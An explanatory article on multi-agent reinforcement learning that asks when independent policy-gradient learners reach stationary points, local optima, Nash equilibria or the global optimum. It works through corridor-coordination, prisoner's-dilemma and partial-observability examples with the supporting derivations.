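# Local optima and stationary points in multi-agent reinforcement learning with independent policy-gradient learners

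## What do independent learners optimise, and what counts as an optimum?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots, vehicles or programs, share an environment, and each learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, mention automated warehouses, cars in traffic, chess and Go among the applications. Often nobody coordinates the learning. Each agent adjusts its behaviour in small steps, in whatever direction seems to raise its own reward, while the others do the same. This process can reach the best behaviour open to the team, but it can also settle on a poor arrangement that no agent can improve alone.

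For example, two warehouse robots must meet in corridor a or corridor b to hand over a parcel. Each robot picks a corridor without knowing the other's choice. Corridor a is the better meeting place and b is acceptable, but if the robots pick different corridors, there is no handover. Once both have settled on b, neither gains by trying a on its own.

### The Markov game

The usual model for such situations is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Barakat (2025), in *Introduction to Stochastic Games and Multi-Agent RL*, lists its components: the agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a starting distribution over states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At every step the agents observe the state and act at the same time. Their combined actions, called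 the joint action, determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. In the warehouse, the state might record where the robots and parcels are, and the joint action is the pair of corridors. With only one agent, the model reduces to the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning.

Agent i's *policy* πᵢ(aᵢ | s) is the probability that it takes action aᵢ in state s. Its *discounted return* is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less. The *value* Vᵢ(s) is agent i's expected return from state s when all agents follow the joint policy π. The *Q-function* Qᵢ(s, a) is its expected return when the agents take the joint action a in state s and then follow π. Both depend on every agent's policy, so agent i's value can fall even if its own policy hasn't changed.

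In most of this theory each agent draws its action by a separate lottery. The probability of a joint action is then a product,

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s),

and a joint policy of this form is a *product policy*. The restriction looks harmless, but most of the difficulties below come from it.

### What one independent learner does

A *policy-gradient* method adjusts the numbers that define a policy, called its parameters. It estimates the slope of the expected return with respect to each parameter (the slopes together are the gradient) and moves every parameter a small step uphill. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explains one of the simplest versions, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent plays an episode with its current policy, records the return that followed each action, and adjusts its parameters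 to make each action more probable in proportion to that return. Actions with large returns gain probability at the expense of the rest. The agent needs only the states it visited, the actions it took and the rewards it received.

Nothing in that recipe mentions other agents, so an agent that has company can run it unchanged. An *independent learner* does exactly this: it updates its own policy from the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and observes neither the actions nor the policies of the others. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, write one step as

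πᵢ ← Proj( πᵢ + η ∇ᵢVᵢ(π) ),

where η is the step size and ∇ᵢ the gradient with respect to agent i's policy alone. Proj stands for the return to the nearest valid probabilities, in case the step has pushed one of them below 0. All agents take this step simultaneously. Here the learner stores the action probabilities themselves, which is the *direct parameterisation*. Under the common alternative, *softmax*, it stores a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them.

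*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguished learners that ignore the other agents from learners that estimate the value of joint actions. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) gave each member of a team its own gradient learner. One advantage of independent learners is that they need fewer parameters. Ten robots with five actions each have 50 action probabilities in every state, while a table over their joint actions has 5¹⁰ entries, nearly ten million. Barakat adds that agents may want to keep their data private, and that a central node able to communicate with all of them may not exist.

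An independent learner optimises its own expected return as a function of its own policy, with the other agents' policies held at their current values. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) gives the exact gradient under direct parameterisation. Its component for action aᵢ in state s is the discounted frequency with which the joint policy visits s, times agent i's Q-function averaged over the other agents' current policies, divided by 1 − γ. Because of this averaging, an action's value depends on what the other agents currently do. For example, a corridor that would be excellent if two robots both used it has a low value for one robot while the other rarely goes there. The other agents are learning too, so the average shifts from step to step.

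If all agents receive the same reward, each agent follows the gradient of the same function with respect to its own policy. Markov potential games extend this property to some games with unequal rewards. In the shared-reward case, this function of all agents' policies is the *joint objective*, and its shape determines which policies learning can reach.

### Two corridors, three stationary points

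The smallest useful example has one state, which recurs for ever, and two agents who each choose a or b. The common reward is 2 for (a,a), 1 for (b,b) and 0 for a mismatch. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, use this game to show how independent learning goes wrong. Let p be the probability that the first agent chooses a, and q the same for the second. Under a product policy (a,a) comes up with probability pq and (b,b) with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so the average reward per step is

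J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq,

with gradient (3q − 1, 3p − 1).

The first agent's slope depends only on q. Choosing a earns it 2q on average and choosing b earns 1 − q, a difference of 3q − 1. The agent therefore moves towards a only if its partner chooses a more than one time in three.

A *stationary point* is a joint policy at which no small feasible change raises the objective to first order. Not every change is feasible at the edges; for example, a probability of 0 can only go up. Inside the square of possible policies, both slopes are zero only at (1/3, 1/3). Along the edge p = 0, the second agent's slope is −1, so only the corner (0,0) is stationary. Along p = 1 the slope is 2, so only (1,1) is stationary. The other two edges give the same corners by symmetry, so there are three stationary points.

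| Joint policy (p, q) | Average reward J | Gradient | Type of point | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): both always choose b | 1 | (−1, −1) | local maximum | yes |
| (1/3, 1/3): both mix | 2/3 | (0, 0) | saddle point | yes |
| (1, 1): both always choose a | 2 | (2, 2) | global optimum | yes |

A *local maximum* is a joint policy whose return is at least as high as that of every nearby joint policy, including those that change both agents at once. The policy (0,0) is a local maximum because J(p, q) − J(0, 0) = p(3q − 1) − q, which is negative for q below 1/3 unless p and q are both zero. The *global optimum* is the joint policy with the highest return overall. Here it is (1,1), which gives a reward of 2, the highest of any joint action.

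At a *saddle point*, some nearby joint policies do better and others do worse. With p = 1/3 + u and q = 1/3 + v, the objective becomes 2/3 + 3uv. Starting from p = q = 1/3, the reward rises if both agents shift in the same direction, falls if they shift in opposite directions, and stays the same if only one shifts.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which no agent can earn more by changing only its own policy. All three points are Nash equilibria. At (0,0), an agent that switches to a earns 0 instead of 1. At (1/3, 1/3), an agent earns 2/3 from either corridor, so it gains nothing by changing its policy. The Nash equilibria therefore include the best joint policy, a mediocre one, and a third that earns less than both.

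Learners seldom reach an exact equilibrium, so the literature measures their distance from one by the *Nash gap*, the most that any one agent could gain by changing its policy alone. A joint policy with a gap of at most ε is an *ε-Nash equilibrium*. A small gap means only that no agent can do much better alone, and the joint policy may still be far from the best one. Suppose both robots choose action *a* one time in ten. They earn 0.83 on average, and either could raise that to 0.90 by never choosing *a*. The Nash gap is therefore 0.07, but the best joint policy would earn them 1.17 more than they earn now.

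If both agents leave the poor corner (0,0) by raising their probability of a together from 0 to t, the reward is 1 − 2t + 3t². It falls to 2/3 at t = 1/3 and returns to 1 only at t = 2/3, so learners that follow the local slope will not leave the corner this way. Wherever p and q are both below 1/3, both slopes are negative and move the policies back towards (0,0). How often learning ends there depends on the starting policies and the learning rule.

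### What a central controller would face

Now replace the two learners by one controller that picks a single distribution x over the four joint actions. Its objective is

J(x) = 2x(a,a) + x(b,b),

which is linear. Take any x, and move a share t of all the probability straight to (a,a). The reward becomes (1 − t)J(x) + 2t, which is higher than before whenever J(x) is below 2. An uphill direction therefore exists at every policy short of the best, and there is no poor local optimum to get stuck in. Zhang and colleagues point out that the controller simply faces a multi-armed bandit, a choice among options with fixed average payoffs.

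Shifting a little probability from b to a raises the controller's expected reward but lowers that of two independent agents. If the controller starts by always playing (b,b) and moves 10% of the probability to (a,a), the expected reward rises from 1 to 1.1. If two independent agents each choose a 10% of the time instead, they play (a,a) 1% of the time, (b,b) 81% and a mismatch 18%, which gives the 0.83 above. Independent agents cannot mix (a,a) with (b,b) without also producing mismatches. Peshkin and colleagues illustrate this with a meal in which the drink is vodka or milk and the food is pickles or cereal. A diner who wants vodka with pickles on some days and milk with cereal on the others cannot randomise the drink and the food independently.

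Product policies form a curved surface inside the set of all joint distributions, defined by x(a,a) · x(b,b) = x(a,b) · x(b,a). The straight line from (b,b) to (a,a) leaves this surface immediately. The objective is still linear, but a linear function restricted to a curved surface can have local optima that are not global.

Requiring agents to randomise independently doesn't rule out the best policy. In the example, that policy is "both choose a", which two separate agents can carry out. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) proves the general result for games of fixed length in which every agent can act on the full joint history. At each step the expected return is linear in the distribution over joint actions, so some single joint action does at least as well as any mixture, and choosing one joint action with certainty is always a product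 policy. The restriction therefore doesn't lower the best achievable return, but it can remove the path of steady improvement towards it.

With many states the controller's objective is no longer linear in its policy, but the conclusion holds in a weaker form. *Gradient domination* is an inequality that bounds the improvement still available in terms of the size of the gradient. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves it for a single learner with direct parameterisation. It implies that a policy with a small enough gradient is nearly optimal, provided the policy visits the states an optimal policy would visit. The result applies to a central controller, which is a single learner that chooses joint actions. For independent learners, the inequality holds only for each agent separately, with the other agents' policies fixed.

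The matrix game in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (2022) also has inferior local optima. Its two players have three actions each, and two of its three locally optimal joint policies are inferior. The gradient vanishes at these policies however the players parameterise them. Restricting what each agent observes can also create inferior stationary points. In a game from *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026), two agents each hold a 0 or a 1, incur a penalty for switching, and save 3 in costs if they match on 0 but 10 if they match on 1. Each agent chooses its action based only on its own number. Always going to 0 is then a stationary point, although a learner that saw the whole state would have no inferior stationary points.

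Averaging over partners can also steer learners away from the best joint action before they have settled on any action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a three-action game in which matching on the first, second or third action gives a reward of 10, 6 or 4. Confusing the first with the second gives −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. Against a partner who still chooses at random, the three actions have average rewards of −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33. Independent learners that estimate action values therefore move towards the third action and get 4, whereas a controller choosing for both agents would get 10 immediately. A gradient learner would start no better, because its initial slopes are the same three averages.

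Garrido-Merchán also warns against the common shortcut of treating a common-reward game as fully equivalent to a single-agent problem over joint actions. The two have the same optimal value, but this doesn't determine how separate agents should choose their actions. If both corridors had given a reward of 2, a controller could have sent both robots to either one, but two robots without a convention might have chosen different corridors and failed to meet.

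### The possible guarantees, from weak to strong

"The learners converge" can thus mean several things. The weakest useful result is that they approach a stationary point. A stronger result is that they approach a Nash equilibrium, and a still stronger one is that they approach a local maximum, where small joint changes also bring no gain. The strongest is that they approach the best joint policy. In the corridor game, the values of these outcomes range from 2/3 to 2.

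Each of these notions implies the next only under favourable conditions. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that stationary points and Nash equilibria coincide when agents observe the full state, parameterise their policies directly and visit every state with positive probability. Every local maximum is then an equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not be a local maximum, as (1/3, 1/3) shows. Outside those conditions, a local optimum need not be an equilibrium. Peshkin and colleagues construct an example in a space of policies with one parameter per agent, where one agent could do better by making a large change to its own parameter.

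The main theoretical question is which of these four outcomes independent learners provably reach. The answer depends on what the agents observe, whether they communicate, and their step sizes.

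## When does each agent's own gradient step climb the joint objective?

In the corridor game, each robot's slope was a partial derivative of the joint objective J, which was easy to see with both policies written down. An independent learner knows only its own policy, but its trial-and-error estimate of that derivative is still correct on average. Peshkin and colleagues showed why for teams that share one reward.

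### One gradient, estimated in pieces

Give each agent k its own parameters wₖ. Under a product policy the probability of a joint action is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(a | s) = log π₁(a₁ | s) + … + log πₙ(aₙ | s).

Only the k-th term contains wₖ, so differentiating with respect to wₖ removes all the others. REINFORCE uses this derivative to estimate the gradient from one episode. It multiplies each discounted reward γᵗrₜ by the sum of ∇ log π for the actions taken up to step t, then adds the products over all steps. REINFORCE's estimate of the part of the joint gradient that concerns wₖ (agent k's *block*) therefore depends on the team's reward and agent k's own actions, both of which agent k observes.

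In the corridor game with p = q = 1/2, the first robot multiplies its reward by 1/p = 2 after choosing a, and by −1/(1 − p) = −2 after choosing b. Its estimate is 4 when both choose a, −2 when both choose b and 0 after a mismatch. These cases have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the average is 0.5, which equals the slope 3q − 1. The robot's estimate is right on average without knowing q, because the reward already depends on what its partner did.

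The proof in Peshkin and colleagues compares n separate learners with one computer that trains the same n separate policies centrally. Both generate episodes from the same distribution and make the same parameter changes, so from the same starting point and data they pass through the same policies. The central computer would therefore also get stuck in corridor b, unlike the controller that could choose any distribution over joint actions.

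The argument still holds when agents don't see the full state and each policy depends only on the agent's own observations, or on those and a small internal memory. Peshkin and colleagues tested this in simulated soccer on a 6 × 5 grid, where two learners saw only who had the ball and what was in the four neighbouring cells. They clearly outperformed a central Q-learner that received both players' observations and sometimes settled on a bad policy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the gradient, because the separate learners could also randomise their actions, while the Q-learner's final policy was deterministic. The pair did worse against two of the three single opponents when they couldn't pass the ball, so they had apparently learned to cooperate to some extent.

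Leonardos and colleagues note that the projection back to valid probabilities also splits by agent. Each agent has its own set of valid policies, and the squared distance between two joint policies is the sum of the agents' squared distances, so minimising the sum means minimising each term. For example, at p = q = 0.1 both slopes are −0.7, and a step of size 0.2 takes both probabilities to −0.04. Each robot resets its own probability to 0, as a joint projection would. A constraint linking the robots, such as p + q ≤ 1, would break the split, because neither robot could tell alone whether the pair had violated it.

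### What the identity needs

The argument assumes that all agents share the same return. If their rewards differ, each agent still correctly estimates the gradient of its own return, but Barakat points out that these gradients, combined into one vector, need not be the gradient of any single function.

It also uses separate parameters. Teams often share one set of parameters among all agents to save data, which Amato treats as a way of adding centralised information to independent learners. The gradient of a shared parameter is then the sum of all agents' terms, and one agent's term can point in the opposite direction to that sum. Suppose two agents get a reward of 1 only if the first takes action a and the second takes action b, and both take a with the same probability x. The return is x(1 − x), with slope (1 − x) − x. The first agent's term, 1 − x, is positive and the second's, −x, is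 negative, and neither alone equals the slope of the return.

Finally, all agents must compute their updates at the same joint policy. Peshkin and colleagues require simultaneous learning and suggest that the arrival of rewards might synchronise the agents naturally. Timing can decide which corridor the robots end up in. Suppose the corridor game starts at p = 0.2 and q = 0.45, with a step size of 1/3. If both robots update together, they move to about (0.317, 0.317), just below the threshold of 1/3, and end in corridor b. If the first robot updates and the second then responds to the new p, they reach about (0.317, 0.433) and end in corridor a. Taking turns also raises J, but it is a different algorithm and follows a different path.

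### What each agent faces while the others hold still

Written out, the *averaged Q-function* in agent i's gradient is

Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where −i stands for all agents except i, and the sum runs over their joint actions. Rewards and transition probabilities can be averaged in the same way. The result is a complete single-agent problem, the *averaged Markov decision process*, with the same states as the game but only agent i's actions. In a warehouse, the chance that a parcel has left the loading bay by the next step may depend on both robots' choices. For one robot, the averaged process contains a single probability for each of its own actions, with the partner's habits built in.

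*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that Q̄ᵢ is the ordinary Q-function of this averaged process. An agent can therefore estimate it with any standard policy-evaluation method, using the states, its own actions and its own rewards. This works only while the other agents keep their policies fixed. If the second robot's probability of a falls from 0.5 to 0.2, below the threshold of 1/3, the first robot's better choice switches from a to b, but estimates from its earlier experience still favor a.

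The learning algorithm in *Gradient play in stochastic games* therefore has two loops. In the inner loop, all agents hold their policies fixed and collect a long run of experience. Each agent then estimates its averaged rewards and transition probabilities by counting, solves for Q̄ᵢ and computes its gradient. In the outer loop, the agents each take one gradient step at the same time. Every agent keeps a small probability on every action, since it cannot estimate the value of an action it never tries. In a test where two agents had to meet in one of two corners of a 3 × 3 grid, they collected 10,000 steps of experience for each of 300 updates.

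Much of that inefficiency comes from discarding old data. A central controller can reuse old experience because the effect of a joint action on the next state never changes. An independent learner observes only the effect of its own action averaged over the other agents' actions, and that average changes whenever the others update their policies.

If the agents all jump straight to the best action in their averaged processes at the same time, they can fail to converge. Suppose the first robot always goes to a and the second always goes to b. The first robot's best reply is b and the second's is a, so they swap corridors and miss each other again. They could keep swapping forever and receive no reward. Small gradient steps avoid this problem because the averaged values change only a little between updates.

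### Unequal rewards: Markov potential games

A common reward is sufficient for the agents to climb one function together, but it isn't necessary. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied *potential games*, games played once in which a single function tracks every player's incentive to change its action. Leonardos and colleagues extend the idea to many states. A Markov game is a *Markov potential game* if there is a function Φ of the joint policy such that, for every agent i, every starting state and every change from πᵢ to πᵢ′ with the other policies fixed,

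Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

Rearranging shows that Vᵢ − Φ is the same before and after the change. It cannot depend on agent i's own policy, so

Vᵢ(π) = Φ(π) + Uᵢ(π₋ᵢ)

for some function Uᵢ of the other agents' policies. Differentiating with respect to agent i's parameters removes Uᵢ and leaves ∇ᵢVᵢ = ∇ᵢΦ. Each agent's gradient is therefore its block of the potential's gradient, under any differentiable parameterisation. Since the projection splits too, agents who each pursue their own reward together perform projected gradient ascent on Φ, and with small enough steps Φ rises at every update until they reach a stationary point. In a common-reward game Φ is simply the shared return.

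The definition has looser variants. In a *weighted* Markov potential game, Φ changes by a positive constant wᵢ times agent i's gain, so each agent in effect climbs Φ with its own step size. In an *ordinal* game, Φ and the agent's return need only move in the same direction, so their gradients may differ.

What the agents climb may have little to do with how well they do as a group. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, and Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, lists it as an example of players who act as though they shared a payoff function despite considerable conflict. Two players each cooperate or defect, with these rewards:

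| Joint action | Rewards | Potential Φ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 0 | 6 |
| One defects | 5 for the defector, 0 for the other | 2 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 3 | 2 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2, and the potential rises from 0 to 2. A player who defects against a defector gains 1 − 0 = 1, and the potential rises from 2 to 3. The potential is therefore highest at mutual defection, even though the total reward is highest at mutual cooperation.

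If x and y are the two players' probabilities of cooperating, the potential is 3 − x − y − xy and the total reward is 2 + 3x + 3y − 2xy. The potential's slope in x is −1 − y, which is always negative, while the total reward's slope is 3 − 2y, which is always positive. Gradient learners therefore climb the potential but reduce their total reward with every step until both always defect. The potential includes what a player gains by defecting but not the loss to the other player, which is 3 or 4. Game theory slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this loss as a negative externality and compare it to joining a congested road.

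### A potential in every state is not enough

Leonardos and colleagues show that a game may not be a Markov potential game even if the immediate rewards in every state form a potential game, so checking each state separately is not enough.

Their simplest example has two states. In one, agent A always receives 2 and agent B receives nothing, and in the other the rewards are swapped. No action affects the current reward, so each state is trivially a potential game. But the state stays the same if the agents' actions match and changes if they differ. In the state that rewards A, A wants to match and B wants to differ. Whatever fixed actions they choose, one of them would rather switch, so the game has no deterministic Nash equilibrium. Every Markov potential game has such an equilibrium, so this game is not a Markov potential game.

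In a state with a potential, agent i's reward is a common part plus a part that its current action cannot change, so the second part drops out of the gradient of that state's reward. But the action can still change which state comes next, and so how much of the second part agent i collects later. Its total reward therefore no longer splits into Φ and a term outside its control.

Keeping the rewards identical in all states doesn't help either. *Gradient play in stochastic games* repeats a prisoner's dilemma and lets the state record whether both players cooperated in the previous round. Take the rewards in the table above and γ = 0.9, and start in the state that records cooperation. Player 1 always defects, while player 2 cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Now let the players change policy one at a time:

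1. Player 1 adopts player 2's conditional policy, and its return rises from 14 to 30.
2. Player 2 switches to always cooperating, and its return stays at 30.
3. Player 1 goes back to always defecting, and its return rises from 30 to 50.
4. Player 2 goes back to its conditional policy, and its return rises from 0 to 9.

Both players are back where they started, but their gains add up to 45. A potential function would need two values 45 apart at that point, so none exists.

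The test can also fail in the other direction. Leonardos and colleagues build a Markov potential game that contains a zero-sum state, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the next step, each agent receives what the other received in that state, scaled up to offset the discount. Both agents therefore get the same total over the two steps, which cancels the conflict. This works only if the probability of returning to the zero-sum state does not depend on the agents' actions.

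A potential in every state suffices if the agents' actions have no influence on the next state, because the agents then play separate potential games in an order they cannot change. Another sufficient condition is that each agent has its own local state, which only its own actions affect, and acts on that state alone. The rewards must then have a potential that covers changes in an agent's state as well as in its action. *Gradient play in stochastic games* describes an example in which wireless devices share a channel. Each device's state is its battery level, and its reward combines its data rate with its remaining charge. The game has a potential even though a device that transmits at higher power slows the others down.

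Recent work relies on similar restrictions. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) assumes separate local dynamics because a potential at each step is easier to verify than one for whole policies. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026), which models traffic, needs a condition beyond a potential at each stage, unless the traffic flow does not affect how the state changes.

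Outside such cases, proving that a game has a potential is difficult. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) say in *Markov α-Potential Games* that few real-world games provably have one. They instead measure how far a game is from having a potential by α, the largest mismatch between an agent's gain from changing its policy and the resulting change in the best-fitting candidate potential. Every game with finitely many states and actions has such an α, and in a Markov potential game it is 0.

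## What does a stationary point guarantee?

Independent learners that climb a joint objective stop at a stationary point, where no agent's gradient points to an improvement. The gradient describes only small changes, but a Nash equilibrium also rules out gains from large ones, such as a robot replacing its whole routine with another. In the corridor game this makes no difference because J is linear in p when q is fixed, so if a small change in p doesn't increase J, a larger change in the same direction won't either. With many states, an agent's policy also determines which states it visits, so its return is no longer linear, or even concave, in its own policy. An agent might then be stuck at a local optimum when another of its own policies would give a higher return.

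Gradient domination guarantees that, at a stationary point, no agent can increase its return by changing only its own policy. This holds under three conditions: the agents observe the full state, their policy parameters are the action probabilities themselves, and they visit every state with positive probability under every joint policy. The rest of this section derives the gradient domination inequality and then drops the conditions one at a time.

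### From a large change to the gradient

Suppose agent i switches from πᵢ to πᵢ′ while the others keep their policies, giving the joint policy π′. Let d_π(s) be the share of discounted time that π spends in state s. The *averaged advantage* Āᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − Vᵢ(s) is what agent i gains by taking aᵢ once in s and then returning to its current policy. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves the inequality in four steps.

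1. The *performance difference lemma* expresses the whole gain through these one-step advantages:

   Vᵢ(π′) − Vᵢ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d_π′(s) Σ πᵢ′(aᵢ | s) Āᵢ(s, aᵢ),

   where the inner sum runs over agent i's actions. This is exact however large the change. Along a path that the new policy generates, each advantage is on average the reward plus γ times the old value of the next state, minus the old value of the present one. In the discounted sum the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the new return minus the old one.
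2. In each state, replace the average over the new policy's actions by the largest advantage. The right-hand side can only grow. The largest advantage is never negative, because the advantages average to zero under the current policy.
3. Replace the new policy's visit frequencies by the current ones. Since no term is negative, this costs at most a factor D, the largest ratio d_π′(s)/d_π(s) over all states. D is the *mismatch factor*.
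4. The remaining sum equals G, the largest value of (π̃ᵢ − πᵢ) · ∇ᵢVᵢ(π) over all policies π̃ᵢ of agent i. This holds because the slope for action aᵢ in state s is d_π(s)Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ)/(1 − γ), and the best π̃ᵢ puts all its probability on the action with the largest advantage in each state.

The result is

Vᵢ(π′) − Vᵢ(π) ≤ D × G.

G is the most that agent i could gain if its return were linear in its own policy, with the current gradient. At a stationary point, G is zero for every agent, so no agent can gain by changing its own policy, and the point is a Nash equilibrium. At a Nash equilibrium, G must also be zero for every agent, since otherwise some agent could raise its return by taking a small step in its best direction. Under the three conditions, stationary points and Nash equilibria are therefore the same joint policies, whether or not the agents share a reward.

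In the corridor game at p = q = 0.1, both slopes are −0.7 and each robot can lower its probability of a by at most 0.1, so G = 0.07. The game has only one state, so D = 1, and the bound equals the Nash gap of 0.07 found earlier.

With more states D can be large, which matters because learners seldom reach a point where G is exactly zero. If the agents' first-order gains sum to at most ε, the Nash gap is at most ε times the worst-case value of D. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a loose upper bound on D of 1/((1 − γ)ρ_min), where ρ_min is the probability of the least likely starting state. For γ = 0.99 and 100 equally likely starting states, the bound is 10,000. A total first-order gain of 0.001 then guarantees only that the Nash gap is at most 10, which is a tenth of the highest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

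Barakat and colleagues also extend the inequality to agents whose goals aren't sums of rewards, such as visiting all states evenly or imitating an expert. The goal must be a concave function of how often the agents visit each state and take each action there. From this they get a short proof that an equilibrium exists. A projected gradient step is a continuous map from the set of joint policies into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one joint policy unchanged. That policy is stationary, and hence a Nash equilibrium. The proof doesn't show that learners reach such an equilibrium.

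### Why one agent gets more from the inequality than several

For a single learner, π′ can be any policy, so if G is zero, no policy is better and the stationary point is a global optimum. For a member of a team, π′ can change only that member's own policy. At (0,0) in the corridor game, one robot's inequality covers the joint policies (p, 0) and the other's covers (0, q), none of which is better than (0,0). The best joint policy, (1,1), differs from (0,0) in both robots' choices, so neither inequality applies to it.

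The derivation of the inequality would fail at its last step if both robots changed together. Moving from (0,0) to (1,1) gains 1 per step, which is the advantage of the joint action (a,a). A central controller has a separate probability for (a,a), so the slope for that probability includes this advantage. Each robot has only a slope for its own choice of a, averaged over what its partner does now. At (0,0) both slopes are −1, so the first-order estimate of the change is −2, although the switch gains 1.

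This also happens in games with more than one state. Zhang and colleagues give each of two agents three states, A, B and C. In A, an agent can stay and collect a reward of 1, or give up the reward and go to B. From B it can reach C, where it receives 10, only if the other agent is in B too. The pair receives about 6.2 per step if both always head for B and about 1.9 if both always try to stay in A. If both almost always stay, an agent that raises its probability of heading for B gives up reward and usually waits there alone, while the chance that both go together is the product of two small probabilities. Both slopes at "always stay" are about −4.7, and learners that start near enough to this policy converge to it.

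### States that the current policy never visits

If a better policy would visit a state that the current policy never visits, D divides by zero and the inequality gives no bound. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* gives a single-agent example that applies equally to a team member whose partners keep their policies fixed. The agent starts in cell 4 of a row of seven and can move left, move right or stay. The reward per step is 1 in cell 1, −3 in cells 5 and 6, and 20 in cell 7. With γ = 0.9, always moving left returns 7.29 and always moving right returns 140.67.

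Always moving left is nevertheless a stationary point. An agent that steps right once from cell 4 gets a penalty of 3 in cell 5 and then turns back, for a return of about 3.2. An agent that always moves left never reaches cells 5 to 7, so changing its policy there doesn't affect its return, and the gradient for those cells is zero. To improve, it would have to change its behaviour in several cells at once.

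If episodes can begin in any cell, the trap disappears. An agent that starts in cell 7 does better to stay than to move left. Once it learns to stay, moving right becomes the better choice from cell 6, then from cell 5, then from cell 4. The visit frequency of a state is at least 1 − γ times its starting probability, so D is finite if every state is a possible start. Designers can arrange this in a simulator, but it's harder with robots already working in a warehouse. If some starts are very rare, D is finite but very large.

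### What changes under softmax

Softmax learners adjust scores instead of probabilities, and this changes the gradient. In the formula that Zhang and colleagues use, the slope for an action's score contains the action's current probability as a factor. In the corridor game, the first robot's slope for the score of a is

p(1 − p)(3q − 1),

and the second robot's is q(1 − q)(3p − 1).

Under the mismatched policy (1,0), the first robot always goes to a and the second always to b. The reward is 0, and either robot could increase it alone: the first would earn 1 by moving to b, the second 2 by moving to a. With probabilities stored directly, the gradient is (−1, 2), so the next step changes both robots' policies. Under softmax, the two slopes contain the factors 1 − p and q, which are both zero here, so the gradient vanishes even though the policy isn't an equilibrium.

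Finite scores give every action a positive probability, so softmax learners can approach (1,0) but never reach it. If the agents also see the full state and visit every state, a gradient of exactly zero still implies an equilibrium. But a small gradient no longer implies a small Nash gap. At p = 0.999 and q = 0.001, both softmax slopes for a are below 0.002 in size, yet the second robot could gain 1.995 by always choosing a. The inequality holds again if the gradient term is divided by the probability that the agent currently gives to its best action, but that probability, here 0.001, can be arbitrarily small.

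The robots eventually leave this region. With a step size of 0.1, the second robot needs roughly 1,250 updates to raise q from 0.001 to 0.002. With direct parameterisation, one update raises q to about 0.2. Anyone who stops training when the gradient looks small may therefore stop at a very bad joint policy.

### States an agent cannot tell apart

The proof chose the best action separately in every state. An agent that sees only part of the state can't do this, because it must use the same action probabilities in all states it can't tell apart. Zhang and colleagues show that with such agents a stationary point need not be an equilibrium, even under conditions that look harmless.

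In their example, a marker stands at one of three positions in a row, L, M and R. If agent 1 chooses ℓ, the marker moves one place left, and if it chooses r, one place right. A move that would take the marker past an end leaves it where it is. The position is the state of agent 2, which has no choices. The team earns 1 per step while the marker is at either end and 0 while it is in the middle. Agent 1 can't see the position, so its policy is one number, the probability p of choosing ℓ.

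In the long run the marker spends a share

d(M) = 1 / (1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p)

of its time in the middle, and the average reward is J = 1 − d(M). At p = 1/2 the three positions are equally likely and J = 2/3. The slope there is zero, because swapping left and right leaves the game unchanged. But with p = 1/4 agent 1 would earn 10/13, or about 0.77, without any change by agent 2. The sum p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p is smallest at p = 1/2, so this stationary point is in fact the worst policy available. An agent that chooses one direction all the time keeps the marker at one end and earns 1 per step, which makes the Nash gap 1/3.

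This doesn't show up in the gradient because the gradient averages over the positions. At p = 1/2, the advantage of choosing ℓ is +1/3 when the marker is at L, since ℓ keeps it there. The advantage is 0 in the middle, where both directions lead to an end, and −1/3 at R, where ℓ moves the marker off the end. An agent that saw the position would choose ℓ at L and r at R. Agent 1 has only one probability for all three positions, and its slope is proportional to the average of the three advantages, which is zero. Better value estimates wouldn't help, as these values are already exact. Zhang and colleagues obtain the same cancellation in a version where agent 1's choice affects agent 2 only through agent 1's own next state, so the result doesn't depend on one agent directly moving the other's state.

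The example refutes the guarantee, but it doesn't show learners getting trapped, since after any small deviation from p = 1/2 the gradient would lead a learner further away.

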